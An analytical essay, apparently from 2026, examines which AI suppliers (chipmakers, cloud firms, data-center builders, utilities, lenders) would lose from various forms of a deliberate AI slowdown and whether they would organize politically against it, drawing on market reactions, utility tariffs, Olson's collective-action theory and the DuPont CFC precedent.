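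The Bank of England reported in July that AI debt was growing fast but was still modest, which had limited the danger. Its staff modelled a scenario in which investors lowered their hopes for AI and American share prices fell 45% over six quarters. In this scenario, companies' borrowing costs rose sharply relative to governments', and British output fell by 2.2 percentage points. More expensive credit accounted for about half of that fall in output and lower share prices for about 36%. British banks had already passed stress tests at least as severe.

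In November the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said that trouble in one area had become more likely to spread. Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) reports that on the same day the Bank set out measures to lower British banks' capital requirements and free about £100 billion for lending. The Bank would be very unlikely to do this if it expected AI loans to cause British banks to fail soon.

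Academic estimates also point to serious but bearable losses. In Hepp's stress test, AI-related shares lose $10 trillion to $14 trillion in value, but credit losses are only $60 billion to $140 billion, or about 6% to 13% of the debt he counts. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh and Zijin Su modelled how missed payments could spread between companies. In their model, preventing that spread among key companies reduced private losses by about 30%, according to Market Business News' *AI data center study traces how a missed payment can spread*.

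Most of the official scenarios begin with disappointing profits, but a deliberate slowdown could have similar effects if it lowered expected demand for computing. Hepp lists regulation among the possible causes of weaker demand, and notes that in July American lawmakers proposed letting the government shut down the most powerful models. Opponents of a sudden halt could cite these warnings, but so could supporters of a gradual slowdown, since the IMF's proposed limits on lending would leave less money for data centers.

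### How a regulated utility earns its money

Hyperion will also need a lot of electricity. Entergy, the local utility, is developing gas-fired power next to the site. A regulated utility such as Entergy usually has a monopoly in its area, and in return a state commission sets its prices. The commission lets it recover its costs and earn a set return on its "rate base", the value of the plants, lines and other assets that serve its customers.

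Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on a new plant, half of it shareholders' money and half borrowed, and the commission allows a 10% return on the shareholders' half. Customers' bills then include $50 million a year of profit:

$1 billion × 50% × 10% = $50 million

If the debt costs 5%, bills also include $25 million of interest. Spreading the plant's cost over forty years adds another $25 million a year, which brings the total to $100 million in the first year, before taxes, fuel and staff. The utility earns less on the plant as customers pay it off. After ten years, $750 million remains in the rate base and the yearly profit is $37.5 million, so the utility has to keep building to keep its profit growing.

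If a data center becomes far more profitable than expected, the utility still earns about 10% on the equity in that plant. It earns more only if the data center's owner wants more power and the utility can build more to supply it. If the data center closes, the commission may let the utility charge the remaining cost to other customers, or may require its shareholders to bear some of it.

Generators that sell at market prices have neither that limit nor that protection. PJM, which runs the grid in all or parts of 13 eastern and midwestern states, pays power plants to be available when demand is high. The price in its main auction rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year beginning June 2024 to $329.17 two years later, partly because of expected demand from data centers. A plant able to sell 1,000 megawatts would have earned about $11 million a year at the first price and $120 million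 at the second, with no new construction. Companies such as Constellation and Vistra, which own many such plants, therefore gain much more than a regulated utility if AI demand exceeds expectations, and lose more if it falls short.

### The utilities' building plans

American Electric Power (AEP), which owns utilities in 11 states, announced in October 2025 that it would spend $72 billion between 2026 and 2030. It expected contracts with large customers, mostly data centers, to add 28 gigawatts of demand by 2030. Its peak demand at the time was 37 gigawatts. With 50% equity and a 10% return, as in the example, a $72 billion addition to the rate base would earn $3.6 billion a year before depreciation reduced it. AEP would do some of that spending even without data centers.

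Dominion Energy serves northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers. In September 2025 it had about 47 gigawatts of data-center capacity at various stages of contracting, much of it early. It planned to spend $50 billion between 2025 and 2029.

Such figures can include much speculative demand, because a developer may ask several utilities for power and build only one site. AEP's Ohio subsidiary had requests for more than 30 gigawatts from data centers. The total fell to 13 gigawatts after the utility introduced stricter terms in 2025 that required customers to make a firm financial commitment.

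### Minimum-take tariffs

Those stricter terms included a minimum-take tariff, under which a large customer pays for most of the power capacity it reserves, even if the capacity goes unused. Ohio's utilities commission approved AEP Ohio's version in July 2025, and Virginia's State Corporation Commission approved one for Dominion that November.

| | AEP Ohio | Dominion in Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Main customers covered | New data centers above 25 megawatts | Very large users, from 25 megawatts |
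| Minimum payment | 85% of reserved capacity | 85% of reserved grid capacity and 60% of reserved generation |
| Duration | Up to 12 years, including a ramp-up of up to four | 14 years |

The Ohio tariff also requires a data center to show that it can afford these payments and to pay a fee if it cancels. AEP Ohio delivers electricity but doesn't own the power plants, so its tariff protects only spending on the grid. Dominion also owns plants, which is why its tariff has a separate minimum for generation.

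Suppose a data center in Ohio reserves 500 megawatts and the grid charge is $5 per kilowatt per month. At full use, it pays $30 million a year. If its tenant stops training models and the site uses no power, it still owes a minimum of 85% of that, or $25.5 million. With seven years left on its contract, it would owe about $179 million in total. Without the minimum, the data center could stop paying, and AEP Ohio would have to recover the money from households and other businesses or from its own shareholders.

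The tariff protects the utility in a slowdown by moving that cost to the data center, but this can increase losses for the data center's lenders, such as banks and pension funds. A tenant that closes a site may have to pay both rent and the minimum electricity bill. If the tenant goes bankrupt, the building's owner may have to keep paying for electricity to preserve the connection, because an empty data center without power would be hard to rent. Those payments leave less money for the lenders.

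Utilities still bear some risk after the minimum ends. If customers pay off a $1 billion investment evenly over forty years, $700 million remains unpaid after twelve years and $650 million after fourteen. At Hyperion, Meta has a fifteen-year electricity contract, while gas plants usually run for thirty years or more. The contract probably makes it expensive for Meta to use its right to leave the buildings after four years, but Entergy and its other customers may have to pay for the plants after the fifteenth year.

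### Whether a protected utility would still oppose a slowdown

Minimum-take tariffs protect the money a utility has already spent, but not the profit it hoped to earn on plants it hasn't built. A pause in training at existing data centers would therefore cost a well-protected utility little, while a halt to new data centers could take away much of its planned growth.

A utility's lost profit overstates the harm a slowdown would do to its shareholders. If a slowdown canceled $10 billion of construction before it started, the utility would give up $500 million a year of profit, but its shareholders would keep the $5 billion they would have invested. If they could earn 8% on investments of similar risk, they would make $400 million a year elsewhere, so their real loss would be $100 million a year. The utility might also find other things to build, such as replacements for old power lines.

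Managers may resist a slowdown more strongly than that sum suggests. Utilities promise investors steady profit growth, and AEP raised its target to 7% to 9% a year when it announced its $72 billion plan. If the construction didn't happen, shareholders could put their money elsewhere, but AEP's managers would have to explain missing the target.

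## Which companies would lose from which kind of slowdown

A lab can slow down without using less computing power, and a government can restrict computing without reducing anyone's wish for it. What a supplier loses therefore depends on what exactly slows. A deliberate slowdown could take at least five forms:

1. A lab delays the release of a model.
2. A lab stops some of its training but keeps serving customers.
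3. The labs together slow the growth of their models' capabilities.
4. A government caps the computing power that labs may use for training.
5. A government limits data centers or their electricity.

### What happens to demand for computing

The effect on demand depends partly on how labs divide their computing power. The best recent figures are Anthropic's for the first half of 2026, when at least 66% of its compute spending went to training, research and internal use, and at most about 27% to serving paying customers. OpenAI may spend a larger share on serving users, because many people use ChatGPT for free.

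Delaying a release leaves demand for computing power mostly unchanged, because the lab has already trained the model and customers can keep using the older one. In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an update planned for October, after it failed internal safety tests. OpenAI now wants to focus on making future models safer, according to *OpenAI streicht KI-Modell nach gescheiterten Sicherheitstests* (Heizereder, 2026). That work also needs computing power. A long delay could send customers to a rival, but the rival would then need more chips to serve them.

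If a lab stops some training, its demand for computing shifts from training to serving customers. Suppose a lab with Anthropic's split stops half of its training, research and internal work and offers the freed capacity to customers. The share available to paying customers would rise from 27% to 60%. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew about 46% between the second and third quarters of 2026. At that pace, customers would fill the freed capacity in a little over two quarters, provided each dollar of revenue needed as much computing as before and customers didn't leave for newer models. Meanwhile, the lab would still owe its suppliers the contracted minimums, but it might postpone new orders.

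If the labs slowed down together, demand would probably keep growing, but less quickly. Most customers would stay with the models they had, because no other lab would be moving faster. But models would become able to do fewer new tasks, and those tasks are a large part of the reason to expect more demand. An agreement to run longer safety tests before each release would hardly affect demand, while an agreement to halt the largest training runs could make some planned data centers unnecessary.

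A government cap on training could have either effect, depending on its design. Suppose the cap limits each training run to what 100,000 chips can do in three months. A lab with 500,000 chips could keep them all busy with five such runs at once, so it would lose only its reason to build a larger cluster. If the government instead halved the total computing power each lab could use for training, every lab would have spare chips at the same time, and customers to rent them would be harder to find.

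If data centers or electricity were limited, customers would still want as much computing as before and would compete for what already existed, so rental prices would rise. An electricity limit would also give owners a reason to replace old chips sooner, since newer chips usually do more calculations with the same amount of power.

### Why chip sellers lose first

A chipmaker earns money when its customers add chips or replace old ones. A company that rents out chips earns money on all the chips it has installed. In any year,

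chip purchases = growth of the installed stock + replacement of old chips

Suppose the cloud companies start the year with a stock of 100 and replace 20% of it each year.

| Growth of the stock | Chips added | Chips replaced | Total purchases | Stock at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 20 | 80 | 160 |
| 30% | 30 | 20 | 50 | 130 |
| 0% | 0 | 20 | 20 | 100 |

If growth stops, chip purchases are 75% lower than they would have been at 60% growth. Rental income stops growing but doesn't fall, because the cloud companies still have 100 chips to rent out.

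Sales would be 75% lower than the chipmaker expected, but the fall from the previous year would be smaller. If the stock also grew 60% in the previous year, it started that year at 62.5, and purchases were 80% of that, or 50. Cutting growth from 60% to 30% would therefore keep the chipmaker's sales the same as the year before. Sales would shrink only if growth fell below 30%, and at zero growth they would be 60% lower. If a chipmaker's share price is based on rapid growth, the company can lose much of its value even if its sales never fall.

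Builders of data centers are even more exposed, because buildings last longer than chips. If owners replace only 3% of their buildings each year, construction falls by 95% when growth stops, from 63 to 3.

The example assumes that chip prices, rental prices and the replacement rate stay the same, that every chip has a tenant and that all buyers slow down together. Several things could change the result:

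- **Rental prices could fall.** If growth stops because customers want less computing, owners may have to cut prices to keep their chips in use. A 25% price cut would reduce rental income from 100 to 75. Long contracts would delay this loss until customers renewed.
- **Owners could keep chips longer.** Oracle has found tenants for chips that are at least four years old. If owners replaced only 10% of their chips each year, purchases at zero growth would be 10, not 20.
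- **Other buyers could keep growing.** If the labs account for half of the growth and only they stop, purchases fall to 50.
- **Customers may already be waiting.** If customers want 110 chips and the chipmaker can produce only 80, demand can fall by 30 before the chipmaker sells any less.

The last two could protect Nvidia for some time if only one lab slowed down, but they would help much less if every lab cut its orders.

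### The market on 14 September 2026

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed. Monday's share prices gave the first broad indication of which companies investors expected to lose from a slowdown.

Chipmakers' shares fell most. In early trading, Nvidia was down 3.2%, AMD 5% and Intel 5.6%, according to Reuters' *Nasdaq drags on Wall St as AI slowdown fears hammer Nvidia, chipmakers* (2026). They recovered little during the day. The Standard's *Wall Street ends down, calls for AI slowdown pummel chipmakers* (2026) gives closing losses of 3.4% for Nvidia, more than 4% for AMD and Broadcom, and more than 5% for the memory maker Micron. The main index of American-listed chip companies closed down 5.9%.

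Most of the companies that buy the chips did better. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in the morning Alphabet rose almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, while Amazon fell about 1.6%. The gains at Alphabet and Meta probably lasted until the close, because communication services, the group of large American companies that includes both, closed up 2.79%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). It is less certain that Microsoft's gain lasted, because the technology group, which includes Microsoft and Nvidia, closed down 1.67%.

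Gil Luria, who leads technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that a slowdown would hurt Nvidia and CoreWeave far more than the large cloud companies, which could stop building data centers and earn money from the ones they had. He compared this to Amazon's decision to build fewer warehouses after the pandemic, when its cash flow rose sharply.

To illustrate Luria's argument, suppose a cloud company owns chips that cost $100 billion and earns $50 billion a year from them after running costs. If it expands by 60% and replaces a fifth of its old chips in a year, it spends $80 billion and is $30 billion short. If it only replaces the old chips, it spends $20 billion and has $30 billion left. In autumn 2026, Amazon and Alphabet were both spending more cash than they brought in, so they had something to gain from building less.

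A company that borrowed to buy its chips would gain less. If it owed $24 billion a year in interest and repayments, only $6 billion of the $30 billion would remain. If its income from the chips then fell by a quarter, it would be $6.5 billion short. This is one reason CoreWeave belongs with Nvidia in Luria's list of losers, even though it rents out chips as Amazon does.

The technology analyst Dan Ives disagreed that spending was in danger. He wrote that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta, software companies and other developers could use the time to catch up. He added that China was not slowing down. In his view, Nvidia would still have plenty of buyers.

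The fall in chip shares suggests that more investors shared Luria's view that day, but Meta's rise fits both explanations, since Meta could spend less or catch up. Amazon's fall is harder to explain, because it planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year and so had a lot to save. Investors may have worried more about its dependence on Anthropic's growth. Amazon's own models are also weaker than Google's, so it had less to gain from extra time.

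Even the fall in chip shares was small compared with the 75% drop in purchases in the example. If investors thought a complete stop in growth would halve Nvidia's value, a 3.4% fall would mean they now thought a stop was about seven percentage points more likely. Many doubted that it would happen. Luria pointed out that no lab had announced a halt to training, and said that until they did, "they're not actually slowing down". Kathleen Brooks of the brokerage XTB took the call more seriously and thought it could mark the end of rapid growth in spending on AI infrastructure, according to Dow Jones' *MÄRKTE USA/Schwach*.

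Oil prices and interest rates also worried investors that Monday, but they can't easily explain a 5.9% fall in chip shares, especially as most companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose. Brent crude came close to $110 a barrel but ended the day up only 1%, according to Choe (2026), in *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*. Higher bond yields make borrowing more expensive and reduce what investors will pay for profits in the distant future. The yield on ten-year American government bonds briefly reached 5%, but it closed at 4.98%, little changed from 4.96% on Friday.

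Some of those gains may also have come from the call to slow down. Intuit, Autodesk and Adobe, software companies whose shares had fallen on fears of competition from AI, rose between 5% and 8%. SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, lost 10.7% in Tokyo, but another likely cause was Altman's statement that OpenAI would probably wait until 2027 to go public, which would delay SoftBank's chance to turn its stake into cash.

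### Days when OpenAI's revenue disappointed

Investors reacted somewhat differently on three days when the bad news was about OpenAI's sales. On 28 April 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed its targets for revenue and users. On 8 October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was close to $50 billion, not the $68 billion widely reported in August. On 4 December investors learned that OpenAI was behind its fourth-quarter sales target.

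| Fall in share price | 28 April | 14 September | 8 October | 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | OpenAI missed targets | Lab leaders called for a slowdown | OpenAI's revenue was below earlier reports | OpenAI was behind target; Nvidia's accounts were late |
| Nvidia | 1.6% | 3.4% | 2.9% | almost 8% |
| AMD | over 3% | over 4% | 4% | 8% |
| Broadcom | over 3% | over 4% | 4% | almost 8% |

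On the first of these days, shares fell most at companies that needed OpenAI to pay its bills. CoreWeave fell 5.8%, more than three times as much as Nvidia, and Oracle fell 4%, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Worries Have Returned to Wall Street. Now Come Earnings*. SoftBank fell more than 9%. Microsoft rose 1%, although OpenAI accounted for a large part of its backlog. Investors seem to have judged that Microsoft could cope if OpenAI grew more slowly than planned.

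The pattern was similar in October, when CoreWeave's shares fell 8% and Oracle's fell 5.5% (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). A source said that the $68 billion included the gross revenue of OpenAI's partners, while the $50 billion was net revenue. At least part of the gap therefore came from counting revenue differently. OpenAI's business may not have changed much, and investors may have sold shares because they had misunderstood the earlier number.

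Investors had other reasons to sell that day. Asianet Newsable's *Nasdaq 100 Ends Lower As Report Of Weaker-Than-Expected OpenAI Revenue Drags Chipmakers* reports that Brent crude rose 4.1% and quotes the market strategist Matt Maley, who linked doubts about AI spending to rising borrowing costs. Ten-year yields reached a multi-decade high during the session but ended the day slightly lower.

Shares in CoreWeave and Oracle can also fall sharply on interest-rate news. On 14 October, during CoreWeave's credit scare, a report of high inflation made further rate increases more likely. Oracle was down 9% that afternoon, while most of the large cloud companies had lost around 2% (Mikolajczak, Kumar R and Chauhan, *Red hot CPI report fuels AI rout*). The cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default reached a record high, as did the cost for CoreWeave's (CNA, *AI infrastructure firms slump as US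 rate hike bets rise*). Part of these two companies' losses on any bad day for AI is therefore due to their debts.

Neoclouds' losses on revenue days can't be compared exactly with those on 14 September, because Roytburg says that neoclouds came under pressure that morning but gives no figures. Microsoft is a little easier to compare, because its shares rose both on 28 April and on the morning of 14 September. On both days investors treated it as safer than the companies that sell chips or borrow to buy them.

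The December fall is the hardest to interpret, because news about Nvidia's late filing came out at almost the same time as the report on OpenAI. CoreWeave lost 12%, according to Deutscher. Choe (2026) reported in *Sharp drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks* that the losses erased the American stock market's gains for the week.

An earlier episode helps separate the two causes. When Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia in November, AMD and Broadcom initially surged, according to WHDH's *Stocks fall but Wall Street notches a winning week*. Investors apparently expected them to benefit from Nvidia's trouble. AMD and Broadcom might have risen again on 4 December if the late filing had been the only bad news, but they fell about as much as Nvidia did. This suggests that investors were worried about demand for AI chips in general, though doubts about Nvidia's accounts could also have made them nervous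 about the whole industry. Russ Mould of the investment firm AJ Bell named a further cause in Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026), which was a warning that week from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cloudflare that companies needed to upgrade their encryption quickly.

Anthropic's shares rose 4% on 4 December. Deutscher suggests investors may have seen OpenAI's difficulty in raising money as good for Anthropic. If OpenAI's customers moved to Anthropic, total demand for computing might hardly change, but Oracle could still lose, because its contract with OpenAI is far larger than any it has with another lab.

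### The days after OpenAI paused

AI shares rose on Friday 25 September, the day OpenAI's pause in training its most capable models became public, though the news may have come too late in the day to affect prices. Microsoft gained 3.7% after announcing new features for its Copilot assistant, and the server maker Dell gained 5%, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as investors buy AI stocks; Microsoft rallies* (2026).

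A better test is therefore Monday 28 September, when the Wall Street Journal also reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The Nasdaq, which includes many technology companies, fell 0.9% that day. But bond yields also reached a 19-year high and oil rose above $100 a barrel after President Trump rejected an Iranian proposal to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. Heizereder, citing the Associated Press, mentions these causes and doesn't attribute the fall to OpenAI.

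Nvidia's shares then rose by more than 1% on each of 1, 2 and 5 October, and its market value approached $6 trillion. The company had announced that its chips were running a faster version of GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Shares Climb to $237 as Blackwell Chips Power OpenAI's Faster GPT-6* argues that Nvidia's share price now depends on growth in serving users, after two years in which training built its revenue. The article gives no figures for the split between the two. It also notes that a faster service could need fewer chips per request, so more use might not increase sales.

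Chip shares fell more after a call for every lab to slow down than after one lab, OpenAI, actually paused. This may be because the pause left OpenAI's existing contracts in place and its rivals free to expand. On the day the pause became public, investors were also responding to an $11.6 billion cloud contract between Anthropic and Akamai, an internet services company. They may also have expected the pause to be short, or have taken the risk into account two weeks earlier. One month of share prices is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

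### Losers and gainers

The table is based on these share-price movements, the purchase-and-rental example, and each company's contracts and debts. It covers a slowdown of at least a year, because most suppliers could get through a few weeks' pause without much harm. The entries are judgments about the likely direction of the effect on each company, and a lab's bankruptcy would make most of the outcomes worse.

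| | One lab delays a release | One lab stops some training | Labs slow down together | Government caps training compute | Government limits data centers or power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD | Little change: the lab still needs its chips | Small loss: the lab may postpone orders, but others are waiting | Large loss: most purchases depend on growth | Large loss if the cap covers total training, smaller if it covers only single runs | Loss: fewer new sites need chips, though owners may replace old chips sooner |
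| Data-center builders | Little change: construction continues | Small loss: another tenant may take a canceled site | Very large loss: buildings rarely need replacing | Loss: labs need fewer giant training sites | Very large loss: the limit stops their work directly |
| Google | Possible gain: customers may try Gemini | Possible gain: Gemini can move ahead | Mixed: it saves on construction, but Gemini slows too | Mixed: the same saving, but the cap also covers Gemini | Mixed: existing sites earn more, but it can't fill all its orders |
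| Microsoft and Amazon | Little change: they sell several labs' models | Little change: the lab still owes its minimum payments | Mixed: they spend less, but their shares in the labs may fall | Mixed: they spend less, but the labs may order less | Mixed: existing sites earn more, but cloud growth slows |
| Oracle | Little change: OpenAI's contract still applies | Small loss at first, larger if OpenAI loses customers | Large loss: OpenAI needs rapid growth to pay for its contract | Large loss if OpenAI can't find another use for its training capacity | Mixed: finished sites gain value, but late ones may lose their tenants |
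| CoreWeave | Little change: customers keep paying | Small loss: other labs may take the capacity | Large loss: lower rents might not cover its debts | Large loss if several labs give up capacity at once | Mixed: running sites can charge more, but unopened ones may be delayed |
| Existing data-center lenders | Little change: tenants keep paying rent | Little change: leases still apply | Mixed: less new debt supports bond prices, but refinancing gets harder | Loss if tenants earn less, little change if they serve more customers | Gain on finished sites, loss on half-built ones |
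| Regulated utilities | Little change: the site still uses power | Little change: minimum payments protect past spending | Loss of planned growth: they build fewer plants and lines | Smaller loss of growth: serving customers still needs power | Large loss of planned growth: fewer new sites connect to the grid |

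## Whether the suppliers act as one political bloc

Nvidia, the data-center builders and the utilities would all lose planned growth if the labs slowed down together. A common loss gives companies a reason to join forces, but many groups with a common interest never do. To act as a political bloc, the suppliers would need four things:

1. Their leaders must see that a slowdown would hurt the other suppliers as well as their own company.
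2. They need an organization, such as a trade association, that settles a common position on how fast AI should advance.
3. They have to act jointly, for example through a shared letter, a lawsuit or a campaign against a bill.
4. They need a way to keep members in line, so that a government can't win over one company by offering it an exemption.

### Why a few large companies organize more easily than the public

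In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people with a common goal often fail to work for it because everyone in the group enjoys the result whether or not they contributed. In a large group, one person's contribution changes almost nothing, so it makes sense to leave the work to others. But one member of a small group may gain so much from the result that contributing is worthwhile even if nobody else does.

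If we add a chance of success to Olson's condition, a company gains by paying for a whole campaign alone when

its share of the gain × increase in the chance of success × total gain > cost of the campaign

Suppose a proposed limit would cost the suppliers a combined $100 billion, and a $100 million campaign would make the limit five percentage points less likely to pass. The campaign is worth $5 billion to the suppliers as a group, so any company that would bear more than 2% of the loss would come out ahead even if it paid for the whole campaign. Suppose the same limit would also be worth $100 billion to 100 million households, or $1,000 each. A household that gave $50 to an equally effective campaign for the limit would raise its own expected benefit by a small fraction of a cent.

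Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would pay for the whole effort alone. The suppliers are probably such a group, because Nvidia's stake is so large. But the smaller suppliers can then keep quiet and let Nvidia pay, so concentrated stakes may make one company very active without the suppliers organizing as a group.

Olson also explained how business rivals can be political allies. Two steelmakers compete for customers, but if both want a tariff, each benefits from the other's lobbying. Competition between Amazon and Google therefore doesn't rule out a bloc. But Olson's argument applies only if the members want the same thing, and a pause at one lab might help Google and hurt Oracle.

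The public side is also better organized than the household example implies. People who live beside a planned data center are few and each has a lot to lose, so by Olson's reasoning they should organize easily, and they have. According to Mint's *Analysis-Oracle, Blue Owl project delay sends ripples through AI financing, sources say*, the research firm Data Center Watch counted 45 projects worth $68 billion that faced community opposition in the second quarter of 2026. Some employees of frontier AI companies have organized too. In July, 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development.

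### Companies with assets on both sides

*Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Jeff Colgan, Jessica Green and Thomas Hale, 2021) describes climate politics as a conflict between two kinds of owners. Some own assets that limits on emissions would devalue, such as coal plants and oil fields, and others own assets that climate change would damage, such as houses on the coast. Each side fights hardest when it could lose everything, but owners whose assets lose value also lose some of the money and influence they could use to fight.

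A slowdown in AI would devalue half-built data centers and the parts that Nvidia has promised to buy for future chips. Unrestrained progress could damage other assets, such as software with undiscovered flaws. Amazon owns both kinds of asset. 虎嗅网's *亚马逊CEO 深度访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of a podcast interview on 23 October, reports that Andy Jassy considers cybersecurity a more pressing threat than AI destroying humanity, because models can find many flaws that people have missed. If Amazon expected a slowdown to cost it $40 billion and AI-assisted attacks to cost it $10 billion, it would have reason to oppose the slowdown, but it would have reason to support the slowdown if it came to expect that this would prevent $50 billion of damage from attacks.

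The comparison with climate politics works less well for the danger that worries Amodei most, losing control of AI. Homeowners threatened by rising seas have a special reason to pay for a campaign, but a loss of control would threaten everyone. The people who would benefit from preventing it are therefore the kind of large, scattered group that Olson expected to stay unorganized.

If climate policy gradually shrinks the coal industry, the industry's power to resist shrinks too. AI suppliers, by contrast, are still adding assets, so they have more to defend each year. Oracle, for example, will have much less planned capacity left to cancel in 2029 than in 2027.

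### How DuPont came to support limits

The chemical company DuPont is the best-known example of a supplier that changed sides. It was the largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published evidence that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. DuPont disputed the need for strict limits for more than a decade.

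The American CFC industry met most of the requirements for a bloc. In 1980 companies that made or used CFCs formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which had hundreds of members and lobbied against further American regulation. In September 1986 the Alliance announced that it would accept international limits on the growth of production, and DuPont also publicly supported international limits. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol a year later. In early March 1988 DuPont's chairman still told three senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Later that month, after a scientific panel led by NASA reported that the ozone layer had already thinned, DuPont said it would stop making CFCs.

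The dates only partly support the usual explanation that DuPont accepted limits on CFCs because it had substitutes to sell. DuPont had dropped most of its research on substitutes around 1980 and stepped it up again in 1986. When it accepted limits, it expected to have substitutes but wasn't yet selling the main ones. Without limits, few customers would have paid several times as much for them. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, writes in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that American producers also feared their own government would restrict them alone, whereas a treaty would bind their European competitors too.

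DuPont could also afford to change its position, because CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue. Nvidia gets 93% of its revenue from data centers, so it has much less other income to rely on. Microsoft and Google look more like DuPont, since they have other profitable businesses and could sell many AI services without ever-larger training runs.

If a slowdown cut sales of chips for training, a chipmaker's closest substitute would be selling chips that run existing models. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, expects demand to be "very durable" as AI moves from training into commercial products, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026). If Tan is right, Broadcom has less reason to fight a cap on training. Asked whether the slowdown debate had changed his long-term outlook, he answered, "No, not in the least," but that was a forecast about sales and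 doesn't show whether he would support or oppose a limit.

### What the chipmakers said in autumn 2026

Amodei's 12 September call for a slowdown led several suppliers to state a position. Huang was the most hostile. On 14 September, he was on stage at the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles, when President Trump phoned him and said the slowdown argument helped China and Trump's political opponents. Huang replied, "We're not going to let that happen, sir."

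Huang also argued that companies should hold back products they don't trust and pause to fix systems they can't control. But he thinks each company should decide this for itself. Business Today quotes him as saying, "We don't need any new laws." On 18 September, in CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* (2026), he urged companies to develop AI "as fast as we can".

Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, treats the CBS interview as a reversal, because Huang had earlier said that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. The headline dates that remark to August, but the article appears to place it at the All-In Summit, only four days before the interview. The two statements are easier to reconcile than Dina suggests, because Huang accepts a pause by a company that has lost control of its own product but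 rejects a common limit on companies that think their products are safe. That position suits Nvidia, which would lose far more from a common limit than from a pause at one lab.

Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, took a softer line on a visit to Taiwan on 6 October. She thinks the industry can make AI safe while innovating as fast as possible, according to Newtalk新聞's *科技領袖倡議放緩AI研發 蘇姿丰：創新與安全可並行* (2026). 聯合新聞網's *AI不能只拚快！AMD蘇姿丰：創新與安全須並進* reports that she does not think AI's risks justify stopping or sharply limiting it, but wants the leading companies to coordinate on safety. She also welcomed Trump's planned "Super Intelligence Force" as a way for those companies to cooperate, according to NOWnews今日新聞's *不相信AI末日論 蘇姿丰：新科技可以兼具市場及安全*. Su and Huang both want rapid progress, but Su puts much more weight on cooperation between companies.

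### What the cloud companies said

Satya Nadella of Microsoft responded to Amodei's essay the next day, welcoming the "deliberate pacing" needed to make AI systems reliably do what people intend (Raj, 2026, *AI must help humanity or it's not worth pursuing*). He also supported Amodei's proposal for "embedded evaluators", outside experts who would work inside the labs with the same kind of access as employees.

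In the same post, Nadella called for spreading AI's benefits faster. The Tribune (2026) quotes him as saying that control must not rest with "a handful of entities" and that businesses should not depend on any one model provider. These views suit a company that sells many labs' models along with its own, though they may also be sincere. They show that Microsoft can approve of pacing without giving up its plans to sell more AI.

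Amazon first commented late on 16 September, in response to a question from Reuters. Its spokesperson wanted labs to test models thoroughly before releasing them but did not call for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon enters AI safety fray, calls for "rigorous testing," safeguards*. The spokesperson also saw "risks" if progress in AI didn't happen "collectively", and expected industry and government to work out protections together. Those protections could be almost anything from shared safety tests to a binding limit.

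Jassy was much clearer about construction, arguing in the October podcast that the country had to keep building data centers because China might otherwise take the lead and set the rules. 凤凰网's *亚马逊CEO：AI业务年化收入超250亿美元，砸2200亿美元仍无法满足需求* (2026) also reports his complaint that politicians were using data centers as an easy villain. Amazon therefore seems more firmly opposed to limits on data center construction than to slower progress in models.

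Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, said Amodei's essay pointed to the "right path forward". Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, reports that Hassabis had already proposed an industry-wide body to test frontier models before release. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was more cautious. He first contributed to the debate with a post on 16 September about AI's uses in health, weather forecasting and education. The post warned of the harm from failing to use AI where it could help, and the Tribune's article on it, *Google CEO Sundar Pichai outlines tech giant’s AI efforts*, mentions no view on pace.

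Pichai went further in an October interview with Kantrowitz, *Sundar Pichai*. He called it "reasonable to be worried" and proposed common standards and independent evaluators, which he compared to accounting rules and auditors. He expected regulation to play a role too. He also said Google had taken longer over its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, because of its capabilities. But he was "so committed to being at the frontier" that Google kept computing power for its own research when its cloud business could have sold it. Pichai thus supports more checks but has not endorsed a slowdown.

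Oracle and CoreWeave appear to have taken no public position on slowing the labs. Larry Ellison, Oracle's co-founder, predicted at the company's conference in late October that AI would make the world "healthier and wealthier". Hale (2026), in *Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison thinks AI could make us all rich*, reports his hope for a "universal high income". Ellison's optimism about AI's effects is compatible with favouring either a fast or a slow path.

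The silence of Oracle and CoreWeave is not evidence for or against their belonging to a bloc. Both would lose heavily from a general slowdown, so they had reason to object. But OpenAI is a major customer of both, and Altman had just endorsed pacing, so objecting would have meant contradicting a customer. They could also leave the argument to Huang, as Olson's reasoning suggests smaller companies would.

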